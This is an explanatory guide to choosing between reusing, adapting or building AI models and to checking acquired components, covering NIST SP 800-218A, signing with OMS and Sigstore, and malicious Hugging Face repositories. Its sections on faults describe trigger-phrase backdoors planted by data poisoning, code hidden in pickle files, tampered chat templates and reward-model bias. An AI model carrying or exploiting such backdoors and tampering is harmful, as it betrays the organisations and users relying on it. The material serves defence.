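# Reusing or building AI models and components, and checking acquired ones before use

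## AI components that organisations acquire, and what can be wrong with them

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) take a model that another organisation has trained, often along with data or tools for adapting it, and fit it into their own software. A component is any part of an AI system that an organisation acquires this way, from a model of several hundred gigabytes to a settings file of a few lines.

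Reusing an AI model saves an organisation the cost of training one, which only a few companies can afford for the largest models. But the organisation then depends on work that somebody else did, usually out of sight. It therefore has to decide when to reuse a component, when to adapt one and when to build its own, and check whatever it acquires before relying on it. Models are harder to check than ordinary software because nobody can read through a model the way a programmer reads through code.

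### How developers train a model

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces for a given input. The program code around the weights is short by comparison and often public. Developers train a model by searching for good values of the weights, usually in stages.

Pretraining is typically the longest and most expensive stage. The developer trains the model on an enormous collection of text to predict each next word or fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the text that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, many facts and the usual structure of arguments and computer programs. The result is a pretrained model, which others can use as it is or train further.

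Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. A law firm might use a few thousand contracts with its lawyers' comments. Because the weights start from useful values, fine-tuning costs a small fraction as much as pretraining, so many organisations adapt existing models and few pretrain their own.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. People first mark the better answer in each of many pairs, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The model in training, called the policy model, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. People do not look at most of these answers, so if the reward model gives high scores to something people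 do not want, the policy model learns to produce it.

### What organisations acquire, and from where

Some developers publish their models' weights for others to download and run, and these are called open-weight models. The weights arrive as files, which a program has to turn back into objects in the computer's memory, a step called deserialisation. A file in Python's pickle format can run code during this step, while a safetensors file holds only numbers and labels. GGUF, a format common among people who run models on their own machines, stores the weights, the settings and a chat template in one file.

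A chat template is a small program, shipped with the model, that converts the separate messages of a chatbot conversation into the one continuous text the model takes in. It adds markers to show whose turn it is and may insert standing instructions. Few users ever open the template, though changing a single line can alter what the model receives in every conversation. Settings files record such things as how many layers the model has and how much randomness to allow in its answers.

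An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights, so one model can serve several purposes with a different adapter for each. Developers also share reward models, which saves others the work of collecting human judgements. Datasets count as components too, because their contents shape a model's weights during training. An organisation that fine-tunes on a downloaded dataset has in effect let whoever compiled it take part in the training.

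Organisations acquire AI components in several ways. They can download models and datasets from a model hub. The best known is Hugging Face, where large companies, university groups and private individuals all upload components. A vendor may supply a model under contract, sometimes embedded in a larger product. With a hosted service, the model stays on the provider's computers, and the user sends requests and receives answers. The checks an organisation can make depend on how it acquired the component. It can inspect the files if it has them, but with a hosted service it can only test the answers and rely on what the provider discloses or promises.

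### NIST's practice for acquired components

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats checking AI components as part of secure software development. Its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) lists practices for software of any kind and divides each practice into tasks. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, July 2024; NIST Special Publication 800-218A) extends the framework to AI. This "profile" of the framework gives each task a priority and adds AI-specific advice for some tasks. It is written for organisations that train models, build software on them or buy the finished systems. Private organisations may use it voluntarily.

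Practice PW.4 concerns the reuse of existing software. It has three tasks (NIST moved a fourth, PW.4.3, elsewhere in an earlier revision).

| Task | Content | Priority | Addition for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PW.4.1 | Acquire and maintain well-secured components from outside developers | Medium | Consider using an existing model rather than making one |
| PW.4.2 | Make components in-house for common needs that outside components cannot meet better | Low | None |
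| PW.4.4 | Verify that acquired components meet the organisation's requirements throughout their life cycles | High | R1: verify integrity, provenance and security before use. R2: scan and test for vulnerabilities and malicious content before use |

The priorities in the table reflect how much each task matters to the security of AI development, not whether buying is better than building, and organisations are free to set their own. The wording of the additions is a better guide to what Booth and colleagues advise on that choice. They separate recommendations, which an organisation should carry out, from considerations, which it should only think about. Using an existing model is a consideration, while checking an acquired one is covered by two recommendations under a high-priority task.

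They do not explain why the advice to reuse is so mild, but the general case for reuse suggests a reason. Reuse saves money and time and avoids new security flaws, provided that someone has already checked the component's security. The argument is strongest for something like a cryptographic module, which does one well-defined job and has been examined by specialists. It is weaker for models, because an organisation cannot assume that anyone has checked them. In their introduction, Booth and colleagues warn that people can tamper with weights, that training data may come from unknown sources, and that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly, which could let hidden code run undetected.

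In the two recommendations under PW.4.4, integrity means that a file is exactly what its publisher released. Provenance is the record of who made a component, how, and from what data and earlier models. The chain of earlier models is called the model's lineage. The record may include attestations, which are signed statements that someone carried out a named step on named inputs and obtained a named output. Scanning a component means examining its files for known signs of trouble, and testing it means running it and studying its output.

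R1 applies to models and to any other acquired AI component. Booth and colleagues give datasets, reward models, "adaptation layers" (their term for adapters) and configuration parameters as examples. They do not name chat templates, but the general wording is broad enough to include them. Other parts of the profile cover the integrity of training data (practice PW.3), the retesting and withdrawal of models, and the separate storage of reward models.

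The profile's expectations of acquirers are in some tension with its expectations of publishers. An acquirer can confirm a file's integrity only if the publisher has issued something to compare it with, such as a digital signature or a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). Yet the profile gives only medium priority to supplying hashes and signatures and to sharing provenance data. Acquirers who follow PW.4.4 exactly will sometimes find that the information it calls for does not exist. Booth and colleagues accept that provenance is not always known, and for training data they advise keeping track of where it is missing. They also suggest that the acquirer and the producers agree in writing on who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest to having done it.

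The profile states other limits. It covers only cybersecurity and leaves privacy, intellectual property and bias to other guidance. It is a starting point for risk-based decisions, not a checklist. It also describes what to do but not how. For example, the instruction to "scan and thoroughly test" a model comes with no method, tool or threshold for passing. NIST has considered adding implementation examples to a later version.

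### Whether the guidance is still current

The profile builds on version 1.1 of the framework, from February 2022, which NIST has since begun to revise. NIST released a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to publish the final text by 31 March, but on 13 April NIST's page *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* still listed version 1.1 as final. Anyone who plans to cite version 1.2 in a contract or policy should check its status first.

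The draft would keep PW.4. NIST lists changes to the examples that accompany task PW.4.4. The draft also adds two practices, one on continuous improvement and one on reliable updates, preferably ones the customer controls. The second would matter to users of hosted models, because the provider may replace the model behind the service.

NIST does not appear to have revised the AI profile itself. In October 2026 the project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed SP 800-218A, with no revision number, among the documents the project will draw on. (The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write that instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST left its older publications unchanged.) The overlays are sets of security controls for particular uses of AI, and they may in time supply some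 of the "how" that the profile lacks. One of the reports that NIST (2026) plans covers adapting and using generative AI, but in October the project page offered only a concept paper and an annotated outline on predictive AI.

NIST is also revising its catalogue of attacks on AI, and the profile cites an older edition. The new draft, released on 9 November, focuses on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

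### Four kinds of fault

An acceptance check is a test that a component must pass before an organisation may use it. One check is never enough, because components can have four different kinds of fault, and a check that detects one kind can miss the others.

The simplest problem is getting the wrong file. A team that wants a well-known company's model might download a copy from an account whose name differs from the company's by one letter. If the copy runs and its answers look normal, trying it out may not reveal the problem, but comparing the file's hash with the one on the company's own site would. A team can also get the wrong file by accident, through a damaged download or an old version with a new label. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the company published, and that model may still be bad.

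A model file can also contain code that runs when the file is loaded. For example, an attacker might hide code in a pickle file to copy passwords from any computer that loads it. The weights in the same file may be flawless, so the model's answers may show nothing wrong. Testing those answers also requires loading the file, which runs the code. The file therefore has to be checked for hidden code before anyone loads it.

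Planted or unintended behaviour is harder to find because it sits in the weights, so a model file can have the correct hash and be safe to load but still contain it. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, a model might write sound code unless the request contains a certain phrase, in which case it leaves a security hole. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor, since the testers do not know the phrase. One way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into the model's training data. Similar problems can arise without an attacker. If the people who compared answers tended to favour the longer one, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and a policy model trained on those scores will become long-winded.

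Finally, a component can be genuine, safe to load and free of hidden behaviour but still be unsuitable for the task or unlawful to use. A company might build a commercial product on a model whose licence allows only research, or give Hungarian-speaking customers a model that learned almost entirely from English. Scanners will not report either problem. An organisation can find such problems by reading the licence and documentation and trying the model on cases from its own work. PW.4.4 calls for verifying components against the organisation's own requirements, so it covers fitness and legality only if those requirements include them. A model can also become unsuitable or unlawful to use after it has been accepted, if the law or the model's use changes while the file stays the same.

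## Choosing whether to reuse, adapt or build

How an organisation gets its model determines which of these faults it can check for itself and which it has to leave to a supplier. Its five main options, in rising order of effort, are to use a hosted model, run an open-weight model as it is, add an adapter or fine-tune the weights, continue pretraining a model on new data, and train a model from scratch.

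| Option | Control | What the organisation can inspect | Privacy | Cost | Dependence on a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Instructions and a few settings | Answers only | Data goes to the provider | A fee per use, little to set up | High: the provider can change or withdraw the model |
| Open-weight model as it is | Version, settings and hardware | Files and weights, seldom the training data | Data can stay in-house | Computers and staff to run it | Low after the download, except for new versions |
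| Adapter or fine-tune | Also behaviour on chosen tasks | Also the added training data | Training examples can stay in-house | Examples, some computing, and a repeat for each new base model | The base model's faults and licence |
| Continued pretraining | Also knowledge of a field or language | Also a large added dataset | As above | Much more data and computing | Still the base model |
| Training from scratch | Everything, from data to design | Everything, if the organisation keeps records | In-house, unless it rents computers | Millions of dollars for a large model | Outside data, libraries and hardware |

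### Using a model as it comes

A hosted model takes the least work, but the user's data has to go to the provider. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as one reason researchers often prefer models they can run themselves. Companies tend to rely on contracts. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed or were piloting AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps). Teams with private data, including one that handled medical records, had agreements forbidding the provider to train on that data.

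Providers also update models without changing their names. For psychologists who use models to rate words, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends keeping a dated copy of every validated result, in case the model changes or disappears. That works for a finished study, but a company that needs new answers every day has to test the model again instead.

Many companies also host open-weight models for others. Their customers get the convenience of a service and are less tied to one supplier, since they can move to another host or download the weights. But the hosts do not all offer the same service. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined request logs, prices and response times from the last quarter of 2025. They argue that a customer is choosing one provider's service at a particular time, with its own model variant,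 text length limit, price, speed and reliability. Test results from one host therefore may not hold at another.

An organisation that runs the weights itself can fix the version, keep its data on its own systems and inspect the model's internals. It also needs enough memory. Qwen-8B, a fairly small model, takes about 8 gigabytes just to load. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) notes that many supposedly open models come without their training data or an account of how the developer selected it. Olmo 3 is an exception, though it trails the strongest models. According to Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, its developers released all the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights, which is enough for somebody else to retrain it.

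A team that runs a model's weights itself also takes on safety work that a provider might otherwise do. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median violation rate of 23.7% for 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for 46 open-weight ones. Openness may not explain the whole gap, because a model's age also matters. An old version of GPT-3.5, which is proprietary, had a rate of 93.3%.

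Open-weight models are cheaper, but whether the saving matters depends on volume. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (words or parts of words) there, while open models cost $0.23. A company that uses a billion tokens a month would pay $1,860 for closed models or $230 for open ones, and the difference would buy a few days of an engineer's time. At a thousand times that volume, the company would save $1.6 million a month by using open models.

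Customers were slow to act on the difference. Closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in that period, and *State of AI* (2026), a study of the same marketplace, found little connection between a model's price and its use. It suggests that customers use closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for bulk work. That may already be out of date, since closed models from the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of the traffic by July 2026, although their absolute use was still growing. Switching models on OpenRouter is unusually easy, so companies with long contracts and carefully tuned instructions will probably move more slowly.

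### Adapting a model or training a new one

Fine-tuning does not always require open weights, because some providers will fine-tune a closed model on a customer's examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o this way on 100 examples to pick out medical terms in text. This required no in-house hardware, but it meant giving up control over how the training ran and paying by the token. With open weights, the organisation sets up the training itself and keeps the resulting model.

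Fine-tuning applies to only one version of one base model. To move to a better version, the organisation has to fine-tune again and repeat its tests. Teams told Pan and colleagues that this was one reason they avoided fine-tuning. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models unmodified and shaped their behaviour through written instructions. Two said the existing models already met their needs.

In continued pretraining, the organisation takes a model's weights and resumes the original kind of training on a large new body of text. It suits a language or technical field that the base model barely covers. *Ecosystem of Large Language Models for Code* (2024) sorts 435 pairs of related models into nine kinds of reuse, and lists continued pretraining separately from fine-tuning. The new training can weaken the model's older abilities, so the organisation has to test those as well. Anything harmful in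 the original weights may also survive.

The biggest companies are no longer the only ones training large models from scratch. Arcee AI used to make tools for adapting other people's models, then moved into pretraining, as covered in Interconnects' interview with the firm, *arcee ai goes all in on open models*. The resulting model has 400 billion weights, 13 billion of which are active for any one token. Two other firms, Prime Intellect and DatologyAI, contributed to the work, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) has co-authors from both.

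### How practitioners decide

The first detailed account of how engineers make this choice comes from Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face*, registry. They interviewed 12 people, whom they found by contacting the users who had uploaded the most models, so these were experienced practitioners. From the interviews they drew up a process with four stages:

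1. **Reusability assessment.** The engineer defines the task, including inputs, outputs, speed, size and licence, and decides whether an existing model could do it. Three interviewees reused models because they lacked the computing power to train their own.
2. **Model selection.** The engineer picks a type of model and then a particular one. Most went partly by popularity, which they took as a sign that other people trusted the model.
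3. **Downstream evaluation.** The engineer downloads a few candidates, fine-tunes them, tests them on the actual task and compares them. If none is good enough, the search starts again.
4. **Deployment.** The engineer puts the model into use, where its size, the available hardware and poor documentation can all cause trouble.

Besides popularity, the interviewees wanted three things that matter especially for models: provenance (details of the data, the design and the training logs), reproducibility (getting the accuracy and speed that the publisher claims) and portability (how easily a model moves to other hardware or another project). They had the most trouble with reproducibility. Some had followed a publisher's steps with the same data and even the same hardware, and still could not match the published results.

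Ten of the 12 people complained of missing information, and nine complained of models that did not perform as claimed. Only three mentioned security and privacy risks. The group was mostly trying to find out whether a model worked, and a process designed around that question can let a harmful model through if it works well.

The interviews describe a period when Hugging Face held a little over 60,000 models and reuse usually meant fine-tuning one of them. By 2024 it held more than a million, according to *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Some of the complaints have lasted. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues, 2024) found that the amount of documentation had not grown over time, although the site had introduced tools for writing it. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024)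 reviewed the research and tested some of its claims against data from the site. It found that popular models had more descendants, which fits what the interviewees said about popularity, and that the best-known models changed faster than the leading packages in ordinary software registries.

Yasmin and colleagues later examined the code of 401 open-source projects that rely on pretrained models. Projects adapted models far more often than they used them unchanged, and 52.6% used more than one model. Only 12% stated which version they used, so most of the others gave no way to tell exactly which model they had run.

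*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 projects through 4,988 releases and found that the projects tended to accumulate models. Of 1,426 changes to the models in use, 89% were additions. In projects where the number of models grew, it typically doubled. When developers recorded a reason, it was most often a new function, but in about a third of cases they had added a model to test or compare others. An organisation may therefore have to choose between reusing, adapting and building many times in the life of one product, and each extra model needs checking.

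Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that 17 of the 20 agent teams used closed models, usually the strongest they could get, because the fees were small next to the wages of the doctors or engineers whose time the agents saved. The three that chose open models had very high volumes or rules against sharing data. This does not show that fine-tuning has become less popular, since open-source projects and company agent teams are different groups with different budgets. The teams chose mostly by trying models out. Three quarters had no fixed set of test cases, so they may have had little to compare a new version with.

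### Picking one model out of many

An engineer who decides to adapt an existing model may have hundreds of candidates. In *How to Select Pre-Trained Code Models for Reuse?*, Bi, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing among 100 models for programming code. The most thorough method, fine-tuning every model and keeping the best, took about 2,700 hours. Choosing by size takes no time but is unreliable. For example, a model with 42.5 million weights spotted security flaws with 65.12% accuracy, while a related model nearly four times as large reached 63.54%.

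Their alternative starts by running 1,000 labelled examples through each model without changing its weights. The model turns each example into a list of numbers that represents the code. One group of methods trains a very simple classifier on these numbers and uses its accuracy to predict how well the full model would do after fine-tuning. Another group measures whether examples with the same label get similar numbers. Ranking all 100 models took about 100 seconds, and Bi and colleagues reported a performance loss of under 6%.

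The saving is smaller than those figures suggest, because the ranking is only good enough to make a shortlist. Bi and colleagues score a shortlist by its best member, on a scale where 0 is the worst model in the collection and 1 is the best. For spotting security flaws, a single pick from the simple classifiers scored 0.35, slightly below the 0.38 for choosing by size. Their shortlists of five and ten models scored 0.71 and 0.94, against 0.44 and 0.55 for size. Finding the best of those ten still means fine-tuning them all, which would take roughly 270 hours if they are of typical size. On an easier task, recognising which algorithm a program uses, a single pick scored 0.96.

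All three tasks in the experiment involved sorting code into categories, and the models collected went up to September 2023 and 3 billion weights. The results may not carry over to large models that write text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models from different families. Because a full run on 100 test problems took about two hours, it ranks the models by quicker measurements, such as how uncertain a model's predictions are at each point in a text.

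*HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for ranking models that needs no labelled examples. It collects information on 71,274 Hugging Face models from descriptions, technical data and user discussions. It scores each model on the user's criteria and adds up the scores using weights the user can adjust, so the user can see which criterion put a model at the top. In 44 test cases, the ten highest-ranked models included the expected one 61% of the time and the right family of models 91% of the time. The expected models were those published researchers had chosen, which were not necessarily the best options. Four commercial chatbots did about as well overall, but without a fixed calculation the user can inspect.

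None of these methods checks for tampering or planted behaviour, so security checks should begin with the shortlisted models. For a team with no system, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) offers a sensible order of work in its subtitle: start small, start open, and validate.

### Comparing the costs

The choice between reuse and building comes down to two sums:

*Cost of reuse = acquisition + adaptation + verification + maintenance + expected loss from an undetected fault*

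*Cost of building = data + training + evaluation + upkeep*

The expected loss is the probability that a fault gets past the checks, multiplied by the damage it would do. A home-made model can have undetected faults too, so a fair comparison adds the same term to the second sum. Building is then the cheaper choice only if

*(fault probability with reuse − fault probability with building) × damage > other costs of building − other costs of reuse*

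This example is an illustration, not a forecast. An insurer wants a model to draft replies to customers' letters and already has several years of letters with good replies. It can fine-tune an open-weight model or train a large one from scratch. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, a page by Hugging Face staff, puts computing costs at around $10,000 for fine-tuning and $10 million for training from scratch. The other figures in the table are assumptions for three years of use. The last column is for a simpler job, discussed below.

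| Cost | Fine-tune an open-weight model | Train a large model | Train a small model for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition or data | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Adaptation or training | $10,000 | $10,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Verification or evaluation | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Maintenance or upkeep | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total before losses from faults | $510,000 | $11,500,000 | $550,000 |

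Training the large model costs about $11 million more. If an undetected fault would do $20 million of damage, building pays only if it lowers the probability of such a fault by at least 55 percentage points, which is hard to imagine. If the damage could reach $1 billion, a reduction of 1.1 points would be enough. A model that handles an insurer's letters is unlikely to do that much damage, but one that controls a power grid might.

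The $10 million may also be too low. Jacob Morrison, Noah A. Smith and Emma Strubell measured the computing behind Olmo 3, and DeepLearning.AI's summary, *A Full Accounting of Models' GPU Use*, reports that development used 82% of it. If $10 million covers only the final training run and the insurer's trial and error takes the same share, its computing would cost about $56 million. A rough check on the $10 million is the 1.72 million hours of processor time that Jones and colleagues cite for Llama 2 70B, which would cost about $5 million at an assumed $3 an hour.

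This answer depends on the assumption that the insurer needs a large model. If it only wants to send each letter to the right department, a small model trained from scratch on its own old letters might be enough, and the two options would then cost almost the same. The extra $40,000 for building would be offset if building lowered the probability of a $20 million fault by 0.2 percentage points. An organisation should therefore work out the smallest model that can do the job before debating the risk of faults.

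The table also shows when reuse would only appear cheap. If the insurer skipped verification, the total in the first column would fall to $310,000, but the expected loss would rise by an amount nobody had estimated. If the insurer ended up with five models, as growing projects easily can, it would pay for most of the checking five times.

### Shared scrutiny and shared faults

Davis, Jajal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reusing Deep Learning Models* that reuse makes economic sense because many users share the cost of developing one model. The same reasoning should apply to scrutiny. If one company finds a fault in a popular model and reports it, the model's other users benefit.

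How much users of a shared model benefit from each other's tests depends on whether they look for different things. Suppose 20 organisations test the same model, each with a 10% chance of finding a certain fault, and publish what they find. If their tests are independent, the chance that all of them miss the fault is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If they all run the same scanner, so that they either all find the fault or all miss it, that chance stays at 90%.

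Popularity is also some guide to the care taken over a model, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked it, because each user may assume that someone else has. Jones and colleagues found that the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face had better documentation than the 1,000 least popular. But Jiang and colleagues found that the ninth most downloaded model on the site, a language model with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no documentation page at all.

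If nobody catches a serious fault in a shared model, it affects every user at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each have their own model, with a 1% chance of a serious fault. On average, one hospital has a problem, and the others can help. If all 100 use the same model with the same 1% chance, the average is still one, but usually no hospital has a problem and occasionally all of them do on the same day. A single hospital faces the same odds either way and may prefer the shared model, because another user might find the fault first. A health ministry has good reason to prefer some variety, because it is responsible for all the hospitals.

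Many open models share a common ancestor. Jiang and colleagues counted 10,247 models on Hugging Face that depended on one design, BERT, although a chart in the same paper gives 1,673 for the most popular design. Shared weights are more worrying than a shared design because models that start from the same weights can inherit a planted fault, and researchers have made backdoors that survive fine-tuning. Software use is also concentrated. In the data Jones and colleagues gathered, over 80% of models derived from others used a single library, Transformers.

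An organisation can lower this risk without building anything by keeping a second model ready. Yasmin and colleagues found that 37% of the multi-model projects they studied had models that could replace one another. The substitute should come from a different model family, since two models derived from the same base model may share the fault.

Building a model removes some of the risks that come with a supplier, such as the model being withdrawn or its licence changing. Banyongrakkul and colleagues describe a developer who replaced a model to avoid its licence agreement and the need for an account. But of 328 changes with a recorded reason, 39 came from outside pressure, and only three of those from new terms or limits on access. Thirteen came from software that no longer worked together, a problem that a company with its own model would still have. The company would also probably train on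 text from the web or from other people's datasets, and anyone who can poison those sources can affect its model without going through a supplier.

A private model also has no outside users to report its faults. Its builder has better records than any acquirer, but must find every mistake with its own staff, who may share the assumptions that caused it. Starting from a fully open project such as Olmo 3 is a possible compromise. The organisation can retrain the model itself, leave out data it distrusts, and still learn of faults that others find in the published code and data, though it would also take on any fault that those others have missed.

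## Confirming that the files are the ones the publisher released

Files that an organisation downloads have usually passed through the publisher's computers, a hub's storage and perhaps a server inside the organisation. Someone could replace or damage them at any of these points. An integrity check compares the files that arrived with the ones the publisher released. It takes little effort and, unlike most checks on a model, gives a yes-or-no result. But the organisation needs a trustworthy record of the released files, and it has to know who the real publisher is.

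### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function computes a short number, the hash, from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the one the publisher announced, the user can therefore be confident that the file is identical to the publisher's.

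The calculation is quick. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) reports a time of 3.3 seconds for a file of about one gigabyte. At that speed, a 140-gigabyte model would take around seven minutes.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as the one the hash was computed from. If both are on the same web page, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash as well. One remedy is a message authentication code, which mixes a secret key into the calculation so that nobody without the key can produce a matching code. This suits a company that moves models between its own servers, but not a public release, because anyone who can check the code has the key and can also forge one.

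A digital signature solves that problem with two mathematically linked keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key will accept, and working out the private key from the public one is not feasible. Signing software hashes the content first and then signs the short hash, as *Sentry* (2025) describes for Sigstore, a widely used signing system. For a message *M* and a hash function *H*:

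*signature = Sign(private key, H(M))*

*Verify(public key, H(M), signature) = valid or invalid*

If anyone changes *M*, its hash changes too and the old signature no longer fits.

### Signing a whole model

A model usually consists of many files. Signing each one separately would be awkward to manage and could let files from different versions get mixed together. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced a standard that covers all of a model's files with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a group that includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, explains the reasoning behind it and, in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), recommends OMS over several older formats. This is not an independent endorsement, since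 Maruseac was also an editor of the CoSAI paper.

The process has five steps:

1. The publisher lists every file in the release, including the weights, the settings, the chat template and the tokenizer (which splits text into the fragments that the model reads).
2. Signing software hashes each file. Several processors can share the work, and the software can hash a very large file in pieces.
3. The software puts the file names and hashes into a list with a fixed layout, the manifest, and signs it. It can also compute a root hash from the whole list, which gives the release a single number as its identifier.
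4. The software saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file beside the model, so the model's own files stay as they were. With Sigstore, a record of the signature also goes into a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from a publisher the organisation trusts. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch means that the check has failed.

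If an attacker replaces only the chat template, the weights still match the manifest but the template does not, so the check fails. If the attacker also updates the template's entry in the manifest to match, the publisher's signature no longer matches the manifest. The attacker can then sign the new manifest with another key, and this signature will be valid, but under the attacker's identity. The user therefore has to specify whose signature the software should accept. For signatures made through Sigstore, the OMS tool requires the signer's identity and the service that verifies it.

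Publishers can sign with their own keys or with certificates from an authority, and the tool's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, also lists support for hardware devices that hold keys. Long-lived keys are risky because a thief can use them to sign malicious files. With Sigstore's "keyless" method, the publisher doesn't have to keep a long-lived key. The publisher logs in to an existing account, such as an email account, and receives a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new key. The public log keeps a record of the signature after the certificate expires, and publishers can monitor the log for signatures they did not make.

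### Why the signature must cover every file

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes it as common practice for publishers to sign some components, such as the weights, but leave out templates and other small files. Its tests of Sigstore followed this practice, so an attacker could change a template without affecting any signature. Signing the whole release and verifying it whenever the model runs would have prevented the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they treat templates and settings as things users are free to edit.

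Users have good reasons to edit settings. A company might shorten the model's answers or add its own standing instructions to the template. It can still verify the original release before making its changes, then sign the result with its own key. CoSAI likewise says that any organisation that modifies a model becomes a producer and should issue a new signature.

A check that only goes through the manifest would miss any added files, because they have no hash there to compare with. CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject uploads that contain such files, and users can do the same with downloads. Leaving some of the listed files unchecked is less of a problem. Hubs often offer one model in several formats, and a user who needs only the safetensors files can verify just those, provided nothing loads the others later.

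### Why verification comes before loading

Loading some model files can run code, so checking them afterwards may be too late. Dhekne designed Modelstamp, a small Python tool from September 2026, to check models before they are loaded. When someone saves a model, the tool writes a companion file with the model's hash, the Python version and the versions of the packages the model depends on. The check compares the model file and the current Python and package versions with this record.

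The software matters because updating a package can change how a model behaves even when the model's own file stays the same. Dhekne tried 14 situations, some with changes to relevant packages and some with changes to unrelated ones, and the tool distinguished them every time. In eight further tests of attacks, the tool caught the changes it was meant to catch and, as Dhekne had predicted, accepted a forgery by someone who held the shared key. It also accepted a replay, in which an attacker puts back an older file together with its genuine record. The tool's own developer ran these small tests, which show that it works as designed but not how well it would work in a busy company.

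CoSAI recommends verifying a model as soon as it arrives and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The second check matters most when a model sits on a shared server for months, since anyone with access could change it in that time.

### Look-alike, re-registered and changing names

Checking that files match a publisher's release helps only if it is the right publisher. On Hugging Face, a model's full name is an account name, a slash and a model name. Anyone can put a famous model's name after the slash, so a user has to look at the account name to see who published the model.

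In May 2026, a repository (a folder that holds a model's files and their history) called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was among the most popular on Hugging Face. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied the original's description almost word for word, but it contained a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the site showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed the repository. That count would have misled engineers who choose models by popularity.

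A larger campaign began in September 2026. The security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, uploaded from seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of the open-weight model Qwen2. According to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the firm's findings, users downloaded the repositories more than 32,000 times. One repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, accounted for 28,412 of those downloads. Instead of a model, it contained a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer, and the hub's automatic scans had not flagged it.

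Pluto Security warned that downloads are not the same as infections. One user may download a file many times, and the script ran only if the user had allowed the repository's code to run. The campaign continued after the accounts were removed. Nineteen new repositories appeared within days, and a copy of the most popular fake was still available when Antipov's report came out.

Comparing hashes would not have protected anyone who took the hash from the fake page. A rule that accepted only files signed by Qwen2's developer, Alibaba, would have blocked all 31 repositories, but it would also have blocked Alibaba's own models if they were unsigned. A simpler precaution is to keep a list of approved account names, each taken from a link on the publisher's website, not from the hub's search results.

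That precaution fails if an account name passes to someone else. If a university group closed its account and the hub later let a stranger register the same name, programs that still requested the group's model by name would receive whatever the stranger had uploaded. The name would be spelled correctly, so even a careful reader would see nothing wrong.

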